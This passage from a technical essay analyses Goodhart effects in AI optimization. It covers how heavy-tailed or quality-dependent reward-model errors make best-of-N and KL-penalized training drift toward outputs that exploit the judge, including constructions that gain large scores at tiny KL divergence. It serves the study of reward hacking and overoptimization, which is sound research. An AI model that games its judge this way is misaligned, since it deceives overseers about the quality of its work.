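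For a judge like this, premise 2 fails in the region that matters, and pushing the player further into that region does no harm. Developers have to measure whether premise 2 holds for a particular judge, using the outputs that optimization finds. Some of those outputs may not be unusual, since a judge can also have blind spots among ordinary-looking answers.

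## How the tail of the judge's error decides what the highest scores mean

Premise 3 is that an extreme score in a rare region is due more to error than to quality. The simplest way to test it is to assume that the judge's error is independent of quality and work out what a very high score then implies about an output's quality. Real errors probably depend on quality, which changes the results considerably. But the independent case shows how much harm noise alone can do, which depends mainly on the tail of its distribution.

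### The same score from three judges

Suppose half of a player's outputs are good (V = 1), half are bad (V = 0), and the judge adds a random error to each. One output scores 4. If it is good, the error was 3, and if it is bad, the error was 4. The chance that it is good therefore depends on how much rarer an error of 4 is than an error of 3. In general, if f is the density of the error:

P(good, given a score of s) = f(s − 1) / (f(s − 1) + f(s))

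If the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, an error of 3 is 33 times as likely as an error of 4. An output that scores 4 then has a 97% chance of being good.

The density of a Laplace distribution falls exponentially on both sides of zero. With a scale of 1, each further unit makes an error 2.7 times rarer, whether the step is from 3 to 4 or from 99 to 100. Every score above 1 therefore gives the same 73% probability that the output is good.

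A Student-t distribution looks like a normal distribution in the middle, but its tails follow a power law. With 3 degrees of freedom, an error of 4 is 2.5 times rarer than an error of 3, but an error of 10 is only 1.5 times rarer than an error of 9, and an error of 100 is 4% rarer than one of 99.

| Score | Normal error | Laplace error | Student-t error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 73% | 64% |
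| 2.3 | 86% | 73% | 76% |
| 4 | 97% | 73% | 71% |
| 10 | 99.99% | 73% | 60% |
| 100 | practically 100% | 73% | 51% |

With Student-t errors, the chance that an output is good peaks at a score of 2.3 and falls as the score rises further.

The example also shows that premise 3 is ambiguous. Quality never exceeds 1 here, so at least three quarters of a score of 4 is error, whichever judge gave it. Read literally, the premise is true of all three judges. Yet with normal errors, an output that scores 4 is almost certainly good. Quality can still determine which outputs score highest when most of each score is error, and that effect matters more than the share of the score that is error.

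The same pattern holds for best-of-N. At N = 100, the judge with normal errors picks a good output 94% of the time, the judge with Laplace errors does so 73% of the time, and the judge with Student-t errors 66%. At N = 1,000, the figures are 97%, 73% and 58%. The Student-t judge does best at N = 11, where it reaches about 73%.

The three error distributions differ in spread as well as in tail, but rescaling them would not change the pattern. Halving the scale of the Laplace errors raises the plateau from 73% to 88% but does not remove it. Smaller Student-t errors would give a higher peak before the same return to 50%.

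### Two theorems about the limit

Kwa and colleagues prove general versions of the first and third patterns. They model optimization as keeping every output that scores at least t, then letting t rise. In both theorems, they assume that error and quality are independent and that average quality is finite.

Their Theorem 5 covers heavy-tailed errors. It has two further conditions:

- The error is subexponential, which is slightly stronger than heavy-tailed. It means that when the sum of two independent errors is enormous, one of them almost certainly accounts for nearly all of it.
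- The tail of quality is lighter than the tail of error by a sufficient margin. For some p > 1, the ratio t^p · P(V > t) / P(X > t) must shrink to zero as t grows.

Under these conditions, the expected quality of outputs above the threshold returns to the average quality of all outputs. The authors use the term "catastrophic Goodhart" for this outcome, in which the score rises without limit but quality ends up no better than without optimization.

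The proof splits the values of quality into four regions and shows that none of them changes the average in the limit. The most important region contains outputs of ordinary quality. Far out in a heavy tail, the probability of exceeding a threshold barely changes when the threshold moves by one unit. With the Student-t errors above and a threshold of 1,000, a good output needs an error of 999 and a bad one needs an error of 1,000, so the good output is only 0.3% more likely to pass. Selection therefore leaves the mix of ordinary outputs almost unchanged.

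The other regions contribute too little to matter. Extremely bad outputs were already rare, and selection doesn't make them more common. Outputs that combine fairly high quality with a fairly large error are also rare, because one huge error is far more likely than both together. Outputs whose quality alone nearly reaches the threshold are negligible because of the second condition.

Theorem 6 covers errors X with tails lighter than exponential, meaning that P(X > t + 1) / P(X > t) goes to zero as t grows. A standard normal error satisfies this condition. It exceeds 5 about 110 times less often than it exceeds 4, and it exceeds 10 about 15,000 times less often than it exceeds 9. Under this condition, if quality has no upper limit, expected quality grows without limit as the threshold rises.

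The proof compares outputs of quality below c with outputs of quality above c + 1, for any quality level c. An output in the lower group needs an error of more than t − c to pass a threshold t, while an error above t − c − 1 is always enough for an output in the higher group. As t rises, the probability of the larger error relative to the smaller one approaches zero, and so does the lower group's share of the selected outputs. Average quality must therefore eventually exceed c, whatever the value of c.

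Laplace errors satisfy neither theorem, because each further unit always costs the same factor of 2.7. They lie on the boundary between the two.

### The price of a larger error

Gui and colleagues cover all three patterns in a single theorem. They assume that quality is bounded and that error is independent of quality, with a positive, reasonably smooth density f. The outcome then depends only on λ, the slope of −log f(x) as x becomes very large. λ measures how much less likely, in nats, an error becomes with each additional unit of size.

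| Error | Limiting slope λ | Expected quality at the highest scores |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | grows without limit | the best the player can produce |
| Laplace with scale b | 1/b | a plateau between the average and the best |
| Student-t, other power laws, log-normal | 0 | the average of all outputs |

As in the example, different combinations of quality and error can explain an extreme score, and each extra unit of quality means that one less unit of error is needed. If the smaller error becomes vastly more likely than the larger one as scores rise, only the highest quality is a credible explanation, but we can no longer infer anything about quality from the score if the difference in likelihood disappears.

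At the plateau, the share of outputs at each quality level v is proportional to its original share times e^(λv). The height of the plateau therefore depends on the player as well as the judge. With Laplace errors of scale 1, a player whose outputs are good 10% of the time instead of 50% reaches only 23% good outputs, however large N is. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive the same kind of plateau for exponential errors and quality spread evenly between 0 and 1. By their formula, quality levels off at 0.90 if the average error is 0.1, and at 0.58 if it is 1.

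This weighting has the same form as the solution for training with a KL penalty. Unlimited search against a judge with Laplace errors of scale b produces the same distribution of outputs as optimizing true quality under a KL penalty of strength β = b. For a player with bounded quality, unlimited optimization against such a judge therefore has the same effect as limited optimization against a perfect one.

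A related result is that if the slope of −log f never decreases, expected quality never falls as the score rises, whatever the distribution of quality. If the slope decreases anywhere, then for some pair of quality levels there is a range of scores over which a higher score means lower expected quality. For Student-t errors with 3 degrees of freedom, the slope rises until the error reaches about 1.7 and then falls. Expected quality peaks at a score of 2.3, where the two possible errors, 1.3 and 2.3, lie on either side of 1.7 and have the same slope.

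Even in the favourable regime, progress is very slow. If errors are normal and quality varies continuously up to some maximum, the shortfall from that maximum shrinks in proportion to 1/√(log N). To halve it, a developer eventually has to raise N to the fourth power, for example from 1,000 to a trillion.

Very few bad errors are enough to produce the unfavourable regime. Suppose 999,999 errors in a million are normal with a standard deviation of 1, and the remaining one comes from a heavy-tailed Student-t distribution. A normal error of 20 practically never happens, so an output with a score of 20 must have received one of the rare errors, and its score is almost no evidence of its quality. Gui and colleagues prove that with any such mixture, the quality of the selected output eventually returns to the average as N grows, however small the heavy-tailed part. At N = 1,000, the rare errors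 change average quality by at most a thousandth of its range, so a developer who tested the judge at that N would see nothing wrong. The typical size of a judge's errors therefore doesn't show which regime it is in.

Limiting the range of the scores doesn't help with best-of-N either. The winner depends only on how the judge ranks the outputs, as Gui and colleagues point out, so any transformation that preserves the ranking leaves the winner unchanged. A developer could squeeze the scores of the Student-t judge into the range from 0 to 1, and best-of-1,000 would still return a good output only 58% of the time. On the new scale every error is small, but the errors are no longer independent of quality, so the theorems no longer apply directly. A judge with bounded scores can therefore have the same problem as one with heavy-tailed errors. (In reinforcement learning the size of the scores matters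 too, so there a limit can make a difference.)

### When quality has a tail of its own

When quality is bounded, as in any task where answers are either right or wrong, only the tail of the judge's error determines what the highest scores mean. The tail of quality can be heavy enough to matter too if a few outputs can be vastly better than the rest, as with research ideas.

Which tail is heavier, and by how much, affects the result only when the errors are heavy-tailed. With normal errors, Theorem 6 applies to any unbounded quality, even one with a much lighter tail than the error. If the errors are heavy-tailed and quality's tail is heavier still by the margin in Theorem 5, the two variables swap roles. Expected error then returns to its ordinary average, and the rest of an extreme score is quality.

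El-Mhamdi and Hoang study the case where quality and the judge's error both follow power laws. The density of quality falls as 1/v^γ and the density of error as 1/x^β, so a smaller exponent means a heavier tail. If γ is smaller than β, the correlation between score and quality among the highest-scoring outputs approaches 1 as the developer selects harder, so the judge becomes more reliable.

The paper states that this correlation is negative if γ is larger than β, but its own formula supports this only when γ exceeds β by more than 1. With β = 4 and γ = 4.5, for example, the constant that the paper describes as positive is negative, which makes the correlation positive. Expected quality also keeps rising in this case. The share of outputs above the threshold t that have enormous quality shrinks in proportion to 1/√t, but their quality grows in proportion to t, which more than offsets the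 smaller share.

So the error cancels the benefit of selection only if its tail is heavier than quality's and the two exponents differ by more than 1. The second condition of Theorem 5 requires the same difference.

### Benign, weak and strong

El-Mhamdi and Hoang distinguish two ways a measure can fail. In the weak form, further optimization stops improving quality. In the strong form, score and quality become negatively correlated among the top outputs, so further optimization lowers quality from its peak. Majka and El-Mhamdi later added a benign form, in which quality keeps rising.

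The three judges in the example illustrate the three forms, and they differ in how far outputs overshoot a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 10 and errors follow a power law whose density falls as 1/x⁴, similar to the tail of the Student-t distribution above. Errors above a large value then average 1.5 times that value. A bad output (quality 0) needs an error of at least 10 to pass, so the bad outputs that pass have an average score of 15. A good output (quality 1) needs an error of only 9, so the good ones that pass average 1 + 13.5 = 14.5. The bad outputs that pass therefore score higher on average, and raising the threshold removes a larger share of the good ones than of the bad ones.

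With Laplace errors of scale 1, passing outputs exceed the threshold by 1 on average, however much error they needed to reach it. At a threshold of 10, the good and bad outputs that pass therefore both have an average score of 11, and raising the threshold keeps their averages equal. With normal errors, the average overshoot shrinks as the required error grows. Good outputs need less error to pass, so their average score is slightly higher.

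"Strong" has two meanings here, which can make the results for independent errors look worse than they are. El-Mhamdi and Hoang use it when quality falls from its peak. Majka and El-Mhamdi use it only when quality falls to its minimum, and classify heavy-tailed independent errors with light-tailed quality as weak. Their summary also lists every combination of light-tailed error and light-tailed quality as benign. This is too optimistic, because Laplace errors are light-tailed by the usual definition but leave the judge stuck at 73% in the example.

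Maier, Maier and David (2025) use these results in *Take Goodhart Seriously* to argue that the strong form is a plausible default for general-purpose AI. They say that avoiding it requires the error to have a thinner tail than what developers really want, and that this is unlikely because errors can grow in the many directions that a training objective leaves unconstrained.

The first step is wrong for independent errors. If quality is always 0 or 1, it has no tail, so a normally distributed error has a heavier tail than quality does. The highest scores still go almost entirely to good outputs. The second step concerns an optimizer that can sacrifice whatever the objective leaves out. The error then depends on quality, so a theorem about independent errors can't show how bad the result will be. The conclusion might still be right, but supporting it requires an analysis of errors that depend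 on quality.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang could not solve the harder case of log-normal errors mathematically. In their numerical calculations, with quality spread evenly between 0 and 1, average quality rose, fell, and then rose again to a new high. They warned that the calculations might be unreliable. Theorem 5 and the theorem by Gui and colleagues both show that, in the limit, average quality returns to its starting value under log-normal errors, so the second rise is temporary if it is real.

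### What simulations show at finite N

These theorems all describe a limit. Gui and colleagues ran simulations to see how much of the pattern appears at realistic values of N. They tested 162 combinations of three quality distributions, nine kinds of error and six correlations between score and quality, from 0.5 to 0.95. For each combination, they drew 20,000 sets of 512 outputs and tracked average quality up to N = 512. They counted a decline only if the drop in quality from its peak to N = 512 was statistically significant.

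In their main test, quality was spread evenly over a fixed range, with a standard deviation of 1. Of the 54 combinations tested, 24 showed a decline, 20 rose throughout, and 10 levelled off or gave no clear result.

| Error | Result up to N = 512 |
|---|---|
| Normal | quality rose at all six correlations |
| Laplace | no decline at any correlation |
| Student-t with 2.5, 3, 4 or 6 degrees of freedom | quality declined at all six correlations |
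| Student-t with 10 degrees of freedom | on the borderline |
| Student-t with 30 degrees of freedom | quality rose at all six correlations |

The ninth kind of error grew with the size of quality, so it wasn't independent.

Every Student-t distribution has a heavy tail, so the theorem predicts that quality will return to the average. With 30 degrees of freedom the return is extremely slow, which is why the last row seems to contradict the theorem. The advantage over a random output eventually shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/30), a factor that is still 0.81 at N = 512. With 2.5 degrees of freedom, the corresponding factor is 0.08. In practice, a judge with 30 degrees of freedom behaves like one with normal errors, even though the two have opposite limits as N grows.

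A high correlation between score and quality delayed and reduced the decline in quality but didn't prevent it. With 2.5 degrees of freedom and a correlation of 0.95, quality fell by 0.30 standard deviations between its peak and N = 512. With a correlation of 0.5, it fell by 0.50 standard deviations. A developer who knew only that the correlation was 0.95 could not rule out either a steady rise in quality or a substantial fall.

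The other two quality distributions gave similar results. With quality of 0 or 1, 28 of the 54 combinations declined. With normally distributed quality, which has no upper limit and so falls outside the three-regime theorem, 17 did. None of the declines occurred with normal errors.

Kwa and colleagues ran a smaller simulation but went up to N = 65,536. When the error had a finite standard deviation, they made the standard deviation of quality twice as large, so most of the ordinary variation in scores came from quality. With normal errors, quality rose throughout. They also tried log-normal errors and two kinds of Student-t errors, each with two distributions of quality. In five of these six cases, quality began to decline once N reached the hundreds or thousands, and in the sixth it peaked at a much larger N.

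The exception was the Lévy distribution, whose tail is so heavy that its average is infinite. These errors were so extreme that selection was useless from the start. Quality never rose noticeably above that of a random output at any N, whereas with other heavy-tailed errors it rose and then fell.

### Useless in the limit, but not harmful

Heavy-tailed independent errors can erase all the gains from optimization, but, as explained earlier, they can't make the result worse than no optimization. With the Student-t judge in the example, the player's share of good outputs ends at 50%, where it started.

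In catastrophic Goodhart, "catastrophic" means that all improvement is lost. How bad that is depends on the starting point. If a player already writes acceptable answers, returning to its average only wastes computation. If only 5% of its outputs are any good and the developer relies on the judge to find them, a return to 5% makes the system useless. Optimization can also produce a worse result than stopping earlier would have, which counts as overoptimization. For example, the Student-t judge falls from 73% at N = 11 to 58% at N = 1,000.

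Independent noise supports only a weak version of premise 3. If the noise has a heavy enough tail compared with quality, extreme scores eventually stop being informative about quality, and more search doesn't improve the output. But the highest-scoring outputs are then good and bad in the same proportions as the player's outputs overall. If the player were exploiting a flaw in the judge, bad outputs would be overrepresented among the highest scores.

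Developers who can measure true quality can use it to help distinguish heavy-tailed noise from a judge's tendency to overrate bad outputs more than good ones. If average quality falls from its peak but stays above that of a single random draw, heavy-tailed noise might explain the fall. If the selected outputs are worse on average than a random draw, the judge must have this tendency, because noise alone can't lower average quality that far, however heavy its tail.

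## What changes when the error depends on quality

When a judge's errors are independent of quality, light tails help. Under normal noise, for example, the highest scores go to the best outputs. But this relies on the noise having the same distribution for good and bad outputs, which is doubtful. Correct solutions to a mathematics problem tend to resemble each other, while wrong ones range from obvious nonsense to subtle, persuasive mistakes. A judge might therefore give correct solutions similar scores and wrong ones widely varying scores. Its errors could still have light tails, but the highest scores would go almost entirely to bad outputs.

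### Normal noise that is larger on bad outputs

Half of the earlier player's outputs are good (V = 1) and half are bad (V = 0). Suppose the judge's errors are normal and average zero in both groups, with a standard deviation of 1 on good outputs and 2 on bad ones. An output that scores 1.3 has a 70% chance of being good, the highest chance at any score. At a score of 3 the chance is 45%, and at 5 it is 1.5%, far below the 50% chance for an output picked at random.

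The decline starts at scores that even a small search reaches. The chance that an output is good drops below 50% at a score of about 2.8, and roughly one output in 18 scores higher than that. Best-of-3 returns a good output 59% of the time, but the rate falls to 50% for best-of-8, 16% for best-of-64, and 3% for best-of-256. For the judge with heavy-tailed Student-t errors, the rate never fell below 50%, however large N was.

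To see why, compare how well each group explains a score s. The log of a normal density is −d²/(2σ²) − log σ plus a constant, where d is the distance from the centre and σ the standard deviation. Good outputs have scores centred on 1 and bad ones on 0, so the log of the odds that the output is good is:

−(s − 1)²/2 + s²/8 + log 2 = s − 3s²/8 + 0.19

The term s comes from the difference in quality and favours good outputs. The term −3s²/8 comes from the difference in spread and favours bad ones. Because it grows with the square of the score, it outweighs the linear term once the score is high enough. With equal noise, the squared terms cancel and only the linear one remains, which is why quality determined the outcome in the independent case.

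Four judges with different amounts of normal noise show how much this matters. Ranking accuracy is the chance that a judge scores a random good output higher than a random bad one.

| Noise on good outputs | Noise on bad outputs | Ranking accuracy | Good at score 1.3 | Good at score 3 | Good at score 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 76% | 69% | 92% | 99% |
| 2 | 2 | 64% | 55% | 65% | 75% |
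| 1 | 2 | 67% | 70% | 45% | 1.5% |
| 2 | 1 | 67% | 54% | 96% | over 99.9% |

If a judge's noise is 2 on all outputs and a developer halves it only on the good ones, ranking accuracy improves from 64% to 67%, but the highest-scoring outputs change from mostly good to almost all bad. The two judges with unequal noise have the same ranking accuracy, but one gives its highest scores mostly to good outputs and the other mostly to bad ones. High scores also become rarer at the same rate for both, so a developer couldn't tell the judges apart from the scores alone.

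A small difference in noise does little harm in practice. If the standard deviation were 1.1 on bad outputs instead of 2, the chance that an output is good would keep rising until its score reached 5.8. It would fall below 50% only above 11, a score that fewer than one output in 10²³ would get.

### The noisiest quality level wins

Gui and colleagues prove a general version of this result, which they call "scale beats shift". They assume that quality is bounded and that the error at each quality level is normal with an average of zero. The standard deviation can vary smoothly with quality, as long as it is largest at a single level that the player's outputs can reach. As the score rises, expected quality converges to that level. If that level is below the player's average, enough search gives a worse output than no search.

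Something similar can happen when the error isn't normal. When outputs are simply right or wrong, the outcome depends on how common each score is among right outputs relative to wrong ones. If that ratio goes to zero at the top, the highest scores all go to wrong outputs, whatever caused the errors. Gui and colleagues find that an extreme score most likely comes from the group with the heaviest tail. If the tails are equally heavy, it most likely comes from the group with the largest spread, and if the spreads are also equal, from the group with the highest quality. A judge could therefore score right outputs higher on average and still rank a wrong one first in a long enough search.

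Their simulations test the normal case at realistic values of N. Quality was spread evenly between −1.73 and 1.73, and the noise was about seven times as large for the worst outputs as for the best. They tried six correlations between score and quality, and in four of them quality had clearly declined by N = 512. At a correlation of 0.5, quality peaked at N = 4 and then fell by 1.94. Since the peak can't have been above 1.73, quality must have ended below −0.2, which is worse than the average of 0 for a random output.

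At a correlation of 0.8, quality peaked at N = 32 and then fell by 0.60, although the judge's ranking accuracy was 0.828. This judge would score well on a typical benchmark, which tests judges on ordinary pairs of outputs. At correlations of 0.9 and 0.95, quality had not declined by N = 512, but the theorem predicts that it will at larger N.

### Unbiased errors are not enough

Even if a judge's errors have light tails and average zero at every quality level, quality may not grow without limit as the score rises. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which quality follows a standard normal distribution. The judge adds normal noise with a standard deviation of 2 when quality is between −1 and 1, and makes no error otherwise. Quality would grow without limit if the light-tailed noise were independent of it, but here it doesn't.

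The paper states that quality goes to zero in this example, but the limit is 1. An output with a very high score almost certainly comes from the noisy band, because a large positive error there is far more likely than an equally extreme quality. The noise is the same throughout the band, so higher quality still makes a very high score more likely, and the quality of the selected output approaches 1, the top of the band. A quality of 1 is better than 84% of what the player writes, so this judge remains useful. If the noisy band ran from −2 to −1 instead, the limit would be −1, which is worse than 84% of outputs.

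Convergence to the limit is also slow. Expected quality is about 0.9 at a score of 2, falls to 0.3 at a score of 4, and recovers only to about 0.6 at a score of 10, which the judge gives to fewer than one output in a million. If the judge made equally large errors on every output, expected quality would be a fifth of the score, so removing the errors on the very best outputs lowers expected quality at a score of 4 from 0.8 to 0.3.

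The forum discussion of *When is Goodhart catastrophic* includes the same example and calls the success of light-tailed judges fragile because of it. When the judge's errors are equally noisy at every quality level, excellent outputs reach the top partly because the judge overrates some of them by as much as it overrates some mediocre ones. If it stops overrating the excellent outputs, the mediocre ones it overrates most take their place.

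If quality is unbounded, expected quality can fall without limit as the score rises, even when the judge is unbiased. *When is Goodhart catastrophic* includes an exercise to construct such a judge. One way is to let the noise grow without limit as quality gets worse.

### When dependence changes the outcome and when it doesn't

Majka and El-Mhamdi set out to drop the independence assumption, and one of their results seems to contradict these examples. They assume that quality and error are jointly normal, with any covariance between them, and that quality has the larger variance. Quality then still grows without limit as the score threshold t rises:

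expected quality ≈ t × (Var(V) + Cov(V, X)) / (Var(V) + Var(X) + 2 Cov(V, X))

Their abstract concludes that dependence doesn't change the kind of Goodhart effect when both quality and error have light tails.

This is true of jointly normal variables but not of light tails in general. Under joint normality, the average error can rise or fall with quality, but the spread of the error must be the same at every quality level. The score is then a rescaled version of quality plus independent noise. The examples above don't fit this model because the spread of their errors changes with quality.

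The condition on the variances also matters, because score and quality become negatively correlated if the error varies more than quality does and is negatively related to it strongly enough. Selecting by such a score gives worse outputs at every level of optimization pressure, including best-of-2, so even a crude test would reveal the problem. In the unequal-noise example, by contrast, a light search improves quality before a heavier one reduces it.

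Majka and El-Mhamdi also report that a positive covariance between quality and error reduces quality at a given score. Suppose quality has a variance of 1 and the error a variance of 0.5. Expected quality at a high threshold is 67% of the threshold if the two are independent, 62% with a covariance of 0.3, and 78% with a covariance of −0.3. This comparison is misleading for best-of-N, because positive covariance also spreads the scores out. At a fixed N, the gain in quality is proportional to the correlation between score and quality, which is 0.82 under independence, 0.90 with the positive covariance, and 0.74 with the negative one. The judge with positive covariance, which exaggerates differences in quality, therefore picks the best outputs.

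In their other case, dependence does change the outcome. Quality follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, so it is never negative, and the judge's error is always positive and tends to be largest on the worst outputs. At any fixed quality above zero, the probability of a large error falls at least exponentially with the error's size. Across all outputs, however, the errors follow a power law, because their spread becomes enormous as quality approaches zero.

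In this case, selecting for high scores drives quality to its minimum. In one version of the model, about one output in 400 scores above 20, and those outputs have an average quality of about 0.0025, compared with 1 for a random output. Independent errors with the same heavy tail would only have brought quality back to 1. The damage therefore comes from the link between large errors and bad outputs, not from the heavy tail alone.

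The paper adds that quality falls faster when the overall tail of the error is lighter, but this again compares outputs at a fixed score. In the paper's model, keeping only the top-scoring fraction p of outputs leaves an average quality of about p when p is small enough, whatever the exponent of the power law. So a lighter tail is no worse at the same selection pressure.

### Closer to extremal Goodhart

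Noise that is larger on bad outputs is a better model of the worry behind premise 3 than heavy-tailed noise is. Heavy-tailed noise that is independent of quality at worst makes optimization useless, but when noise is larger on bad outputs, quality can fall as the score rises at high scores, as it does in extremal Goodhart. Kwa and colleagues suspect that some dependence between error and quality explains the overoptimization that Gao and colleagues measured, because the reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested appeared to have light tails.

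A commenter on *When is Goodhart catastrophic* found it implausible that error is independent of quality, because a measure that works in ordinary cases can fail in extreme ones. For example, smiling faces usually indicate happy people, but they wouldn't in a world with more lifelike models of people than actual people. The examples of unequal noise above address only part of this objection, because in them the judge is still right on average about every kind of output.

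Under Premise 2, the judge errs more on unfamiliar outputs, which aren't necessarily bad. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 1 on familiar outputs and 2 on unfamiliar ones, regardless of quality. Extreme scores then go to unfamiliar outputs, and the result depends on how many of those are good. If half are good, an unfamiliar output that scores 5 has a 75% chance of being good. If only 1% are good, the chance is 3%, and it doesn't reach 50% until a score of about 19. Good outputs would dominate above that, but no search would find a score that high, so in practice the search usually returns a bad output.

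So even without heavy tails or bias, premise 2 can make optimization harmful if the unfamiliar outputs are mostly bad. That seems likely when they are gibberish, but it is less clear for a more capable player, whose unfamiliar outputs might include correct solutions that the starting model could not have written.

### Errors that are unrelated to quality, or larger on good outputs

This mathematics doesn't show that real judges err more on bad outputs. For example, a judge might overrate a confident tone, which might be no more common in bad outputs than in good ones. Kwa and colleagues suggest that it might be possible to build reward models whose errors are unrelated to what people prefer.

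Errors could also be larger on good outputs. The original post, *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, suggests that ambitious plans probably vary more in quality and are harder to evaluate. If the best outputs are the hardest to judge, the theorem implies that extreme scores go to those outputs, which helps the developer. In the simulations by Gui and colleagues, when the noise was largest on the best outputs, average quality was highest at N = 512 for all six correlations. This helps only if the judge sometimes overrates excellent outputs.

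Noise can also be largest at both extremes. Gui and colleagues tested errors proportional to the absolute value of quality, so that the best and worst outputs were equally noisy. Quality never declined, because the noise favoured neither extreme and the best outputs had the advantage in quality. If the worst possible output had been further from zero than the best, it would have been noisier, and selection would have ended there.

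The post also suggests that some very good plans may be easier to evaluate, such as formal proofs that a computer can check. Accuracy on good outputs isn't enough, though, as the judge with noise of 1 and 2 shows. Formal proofs are safe because a proof checker also rejects the wrong ones. A judge that reliably recognizes a valid argument but sometimes gives an invalid one a very high score has the dangerous kind of unequal noise.

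## What penalties on drift and limits on search can prevent

When a judge makes larger errors on bad outputs, those errors cause harm at high scores, so developers can try to limit optimization. In reinforcement learning, they traditionally use a KL penalty. In best-of-N, they can limit N or replace the rule that always picks the highest-scoring output.

According to Kwa and colleagues, the hope behind the KL penalty is that the reward model is accurate enough near the starting model to improve it, and that the penalty keeps the player in that region. But *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that the player still maximizes the same flawed score, only over a smaller set of behaviours. The hope therefore depends on a small KL divergence ruling out serious exploitation.

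### Unlimited scores at almost no KL divergence

Kwa and colleagues prove in Theorem 1 that when scores are heavy-tailed, a limit on KL divergence does not cap the average score. However high the target for the average score and however small the limit on KL divergence, some distribution of outputs satisfies both.

Suppose a fraction 1/t³ of the starting model's outputs score above t, for every t of at least 1. The average score is then 1.5, and the outputs above any given t average 1.5t. Now take a second model that behaves like the starting model, except that it produces outputs scoring above t with probability 10/t. These outputs contribute (10/t) × 1.5t = 15 to its average score, however large t is. Because they appear 10t² times as often as in the starting model, the KL divergence between the two models is roughly (10/t) × log(10t²). This goes to zero as t grows, because 10/t shrinks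 faster than the logarithm rises.

| t | Share of outputs above t, before | After | Rise in average score | KL divergence (nats) | Amplification factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million | 10% | 15 | 1.06 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1% | 15 | 0.15 | 316 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10¹⁵ | 0.01% | 15 | 0.0024 | 3,162 |

A larger gain requires little more drift. A player that produces outputs that score above 10 million with probability 0.01% raises the average score by 1,500 while drifting only 0.0038 nats. A stronger penalty doesn't solve the problem either. With β = 1,000, the penalty for the player in the last row is 2.4, less than its gain of 15.

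If quality lies between 0 and 1, that player's average quality differs from the starting model's by at most 0.0001, because it behaves differently only 0.01% of the time, so nearly all of the extra score is error. The small KL divergence gave no protection because the amplification factor, which limits how far the judge's average error can rise, grows as the KL divergence shrinks, as the last column shows.

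Theorem 3 extends the result to language models, which write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It assumes that the score depends only on the finished text. The proof raises the probability of every text that scores above t by the same factor, then constructs a player whose token-by-token choices produce exactly that distribution.

### When the penalty does work

With light-tailed scores, the same trick requires a large KL divergence. If a fraction e^(−t) of outputs score above t, producing them with probability 10/t raises the average score by about 10 but requires about 10 nats of KL divergence, however large t is. More generally, by Theorem 2, a limit on KL divergence also limits the average of a light-tailed score, and the average returns to its starting value as the divergence goes to zero. For a normally distributed score, the average can rise by at most √(2 × KL)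 standard deviations, so 0.0024 nats allows a rise of at most 0.07 standard deviations.

Theorem 2 also applies to quality, where it describes catastrophic Goodhart under a KL penalty. If quality is light-tailed and the judge's errors are heavy-tailed, a player can have an arbitrarily high average score even as its KL divergence approaches zero, but its average quality must return to its starting level.

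Theorem 4 covers the favourable case, in which error and quality are both light-tailed and independent of each other, and quality has no upper limit. The optimal player's average quality then grows without limit as β falls to zero. The optimal player reweights each output by e^(U/β), which equals e^(V/β) × e^(X/β). Because error is independent of quality, the second factor has the same average effect on good and bad outputs. The player therefore reaches the same average quality as it would with a perfect judge and the same β, although the error makes it drift further.

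The theorem is stated for light-tailed errors, but it needs a stronger condition, that the tails are lighter than exponential. For example, if the errors follow a Laplace distribution with scale 1, no player is optimal once the penalty weight β drops below 1, because the score minus the penalty can then rise without limit.

It matters more that the judge's error be independent of quality. Take the earlier judge, with normal noise of 1 on good outputs and 2 on bad ones, and a player whose outputs are half good. Under a KL penalty, the odds that the optimal player's output is good are e^(1/β − 3/(2β²)). The share of good outputs peaks at 54% when β = 3, then falls as the penalty weakens, to 38% at β = 1 and 2% at β = 0.5. If the noise were 1 on all outputs, the shares at those three values of β would be 58%, 73% and 88%. So a strong penalty limits the damage from unequal noise, but it also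 allows almost no improvement. Even the best β does worse than best-of-3, which returns a good output 59% of the time.

### Whether training would find such a player

Theorems 1 and 3 prove that these players exist, but Kwa and colleagues caution that training may not find them, as they are one of many families of high-scoring players. Kwa and colleagues think the score and the KL divergence would more likely both keep growing, in which case quality might grow too.

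Random sampling from the starting model would rarely produce the outputs that the trick requires. Wang's longest runs scored 16,000 answers. If scores followed the 1/t³ law, the highest of 16,000 answers from the starting model would typically be around 30, and only one answer in a billion would score above 1,000. Training could still reach such scores in stages, since each step changes what the player writes.

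Kwa and colleagues do expect the failure in some common set-ups, such as when developers adjust β during training to hold the KL divergence near a target. They imagine a player who controls three things: the quality of its ordinary outputs, how often it exploits the judge, and how extreme the exploiting outputs are. More extreme outputs increase the KL divergence, so the player has to reduce it elsewhere. Once exploitation supplies most of the score, exploiting less often would lower the score a lot, while letting quality slip back towards its starting level would lower it very little. They therefore think quality probably ends up close to where it began. The argument is informal, and they did not test it in training.

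### Penalties on rare, large changes

The player in the table's last row seldom does anything unusual, but it produces its extreme outputs 100 billion times as often as the starting model did. KL divergence counts only the logarithm of that ratio. A Rényi divergence of order α, where α is greater than 1, raises the ratio w to a power before averaging:

D_α = log(average of w^α before optimization) / (α − 1)

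As α approaches 1, this becomes the KL divergence. At order 2, it is twice the logarithm of the amplification factor. It therefore rises from 9.2 to 11.5 to 16.1 nats down the rows of the table, while the KL divergence falls.

*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) derives the optimal policy under a limit on Rényi divergence. This policy never produces outputs that score below some threshold, and it reweights the others in proportion to a power of their distance above the threshold. At order 2, an output 10 points above the threshold gets 10 times the weight of one that is 1 point above. A KL penalty with β = 1 would give it about 8,100 times the weight.

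A fixed limit on the Rényi divergence provably limits the average score too, provided the score's tail shrinks at least as fast as exp(−t^θ), up to scale, for some θ above zero. That condition covers many heavy-tailed distributions but not power laws such as 1/t³. For order 2, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality covers many of the remaining cases. If the score has a finite standard deviation, limiting the divergence to 1 nat means the average can rise by at most about 1.3 standard deviations.

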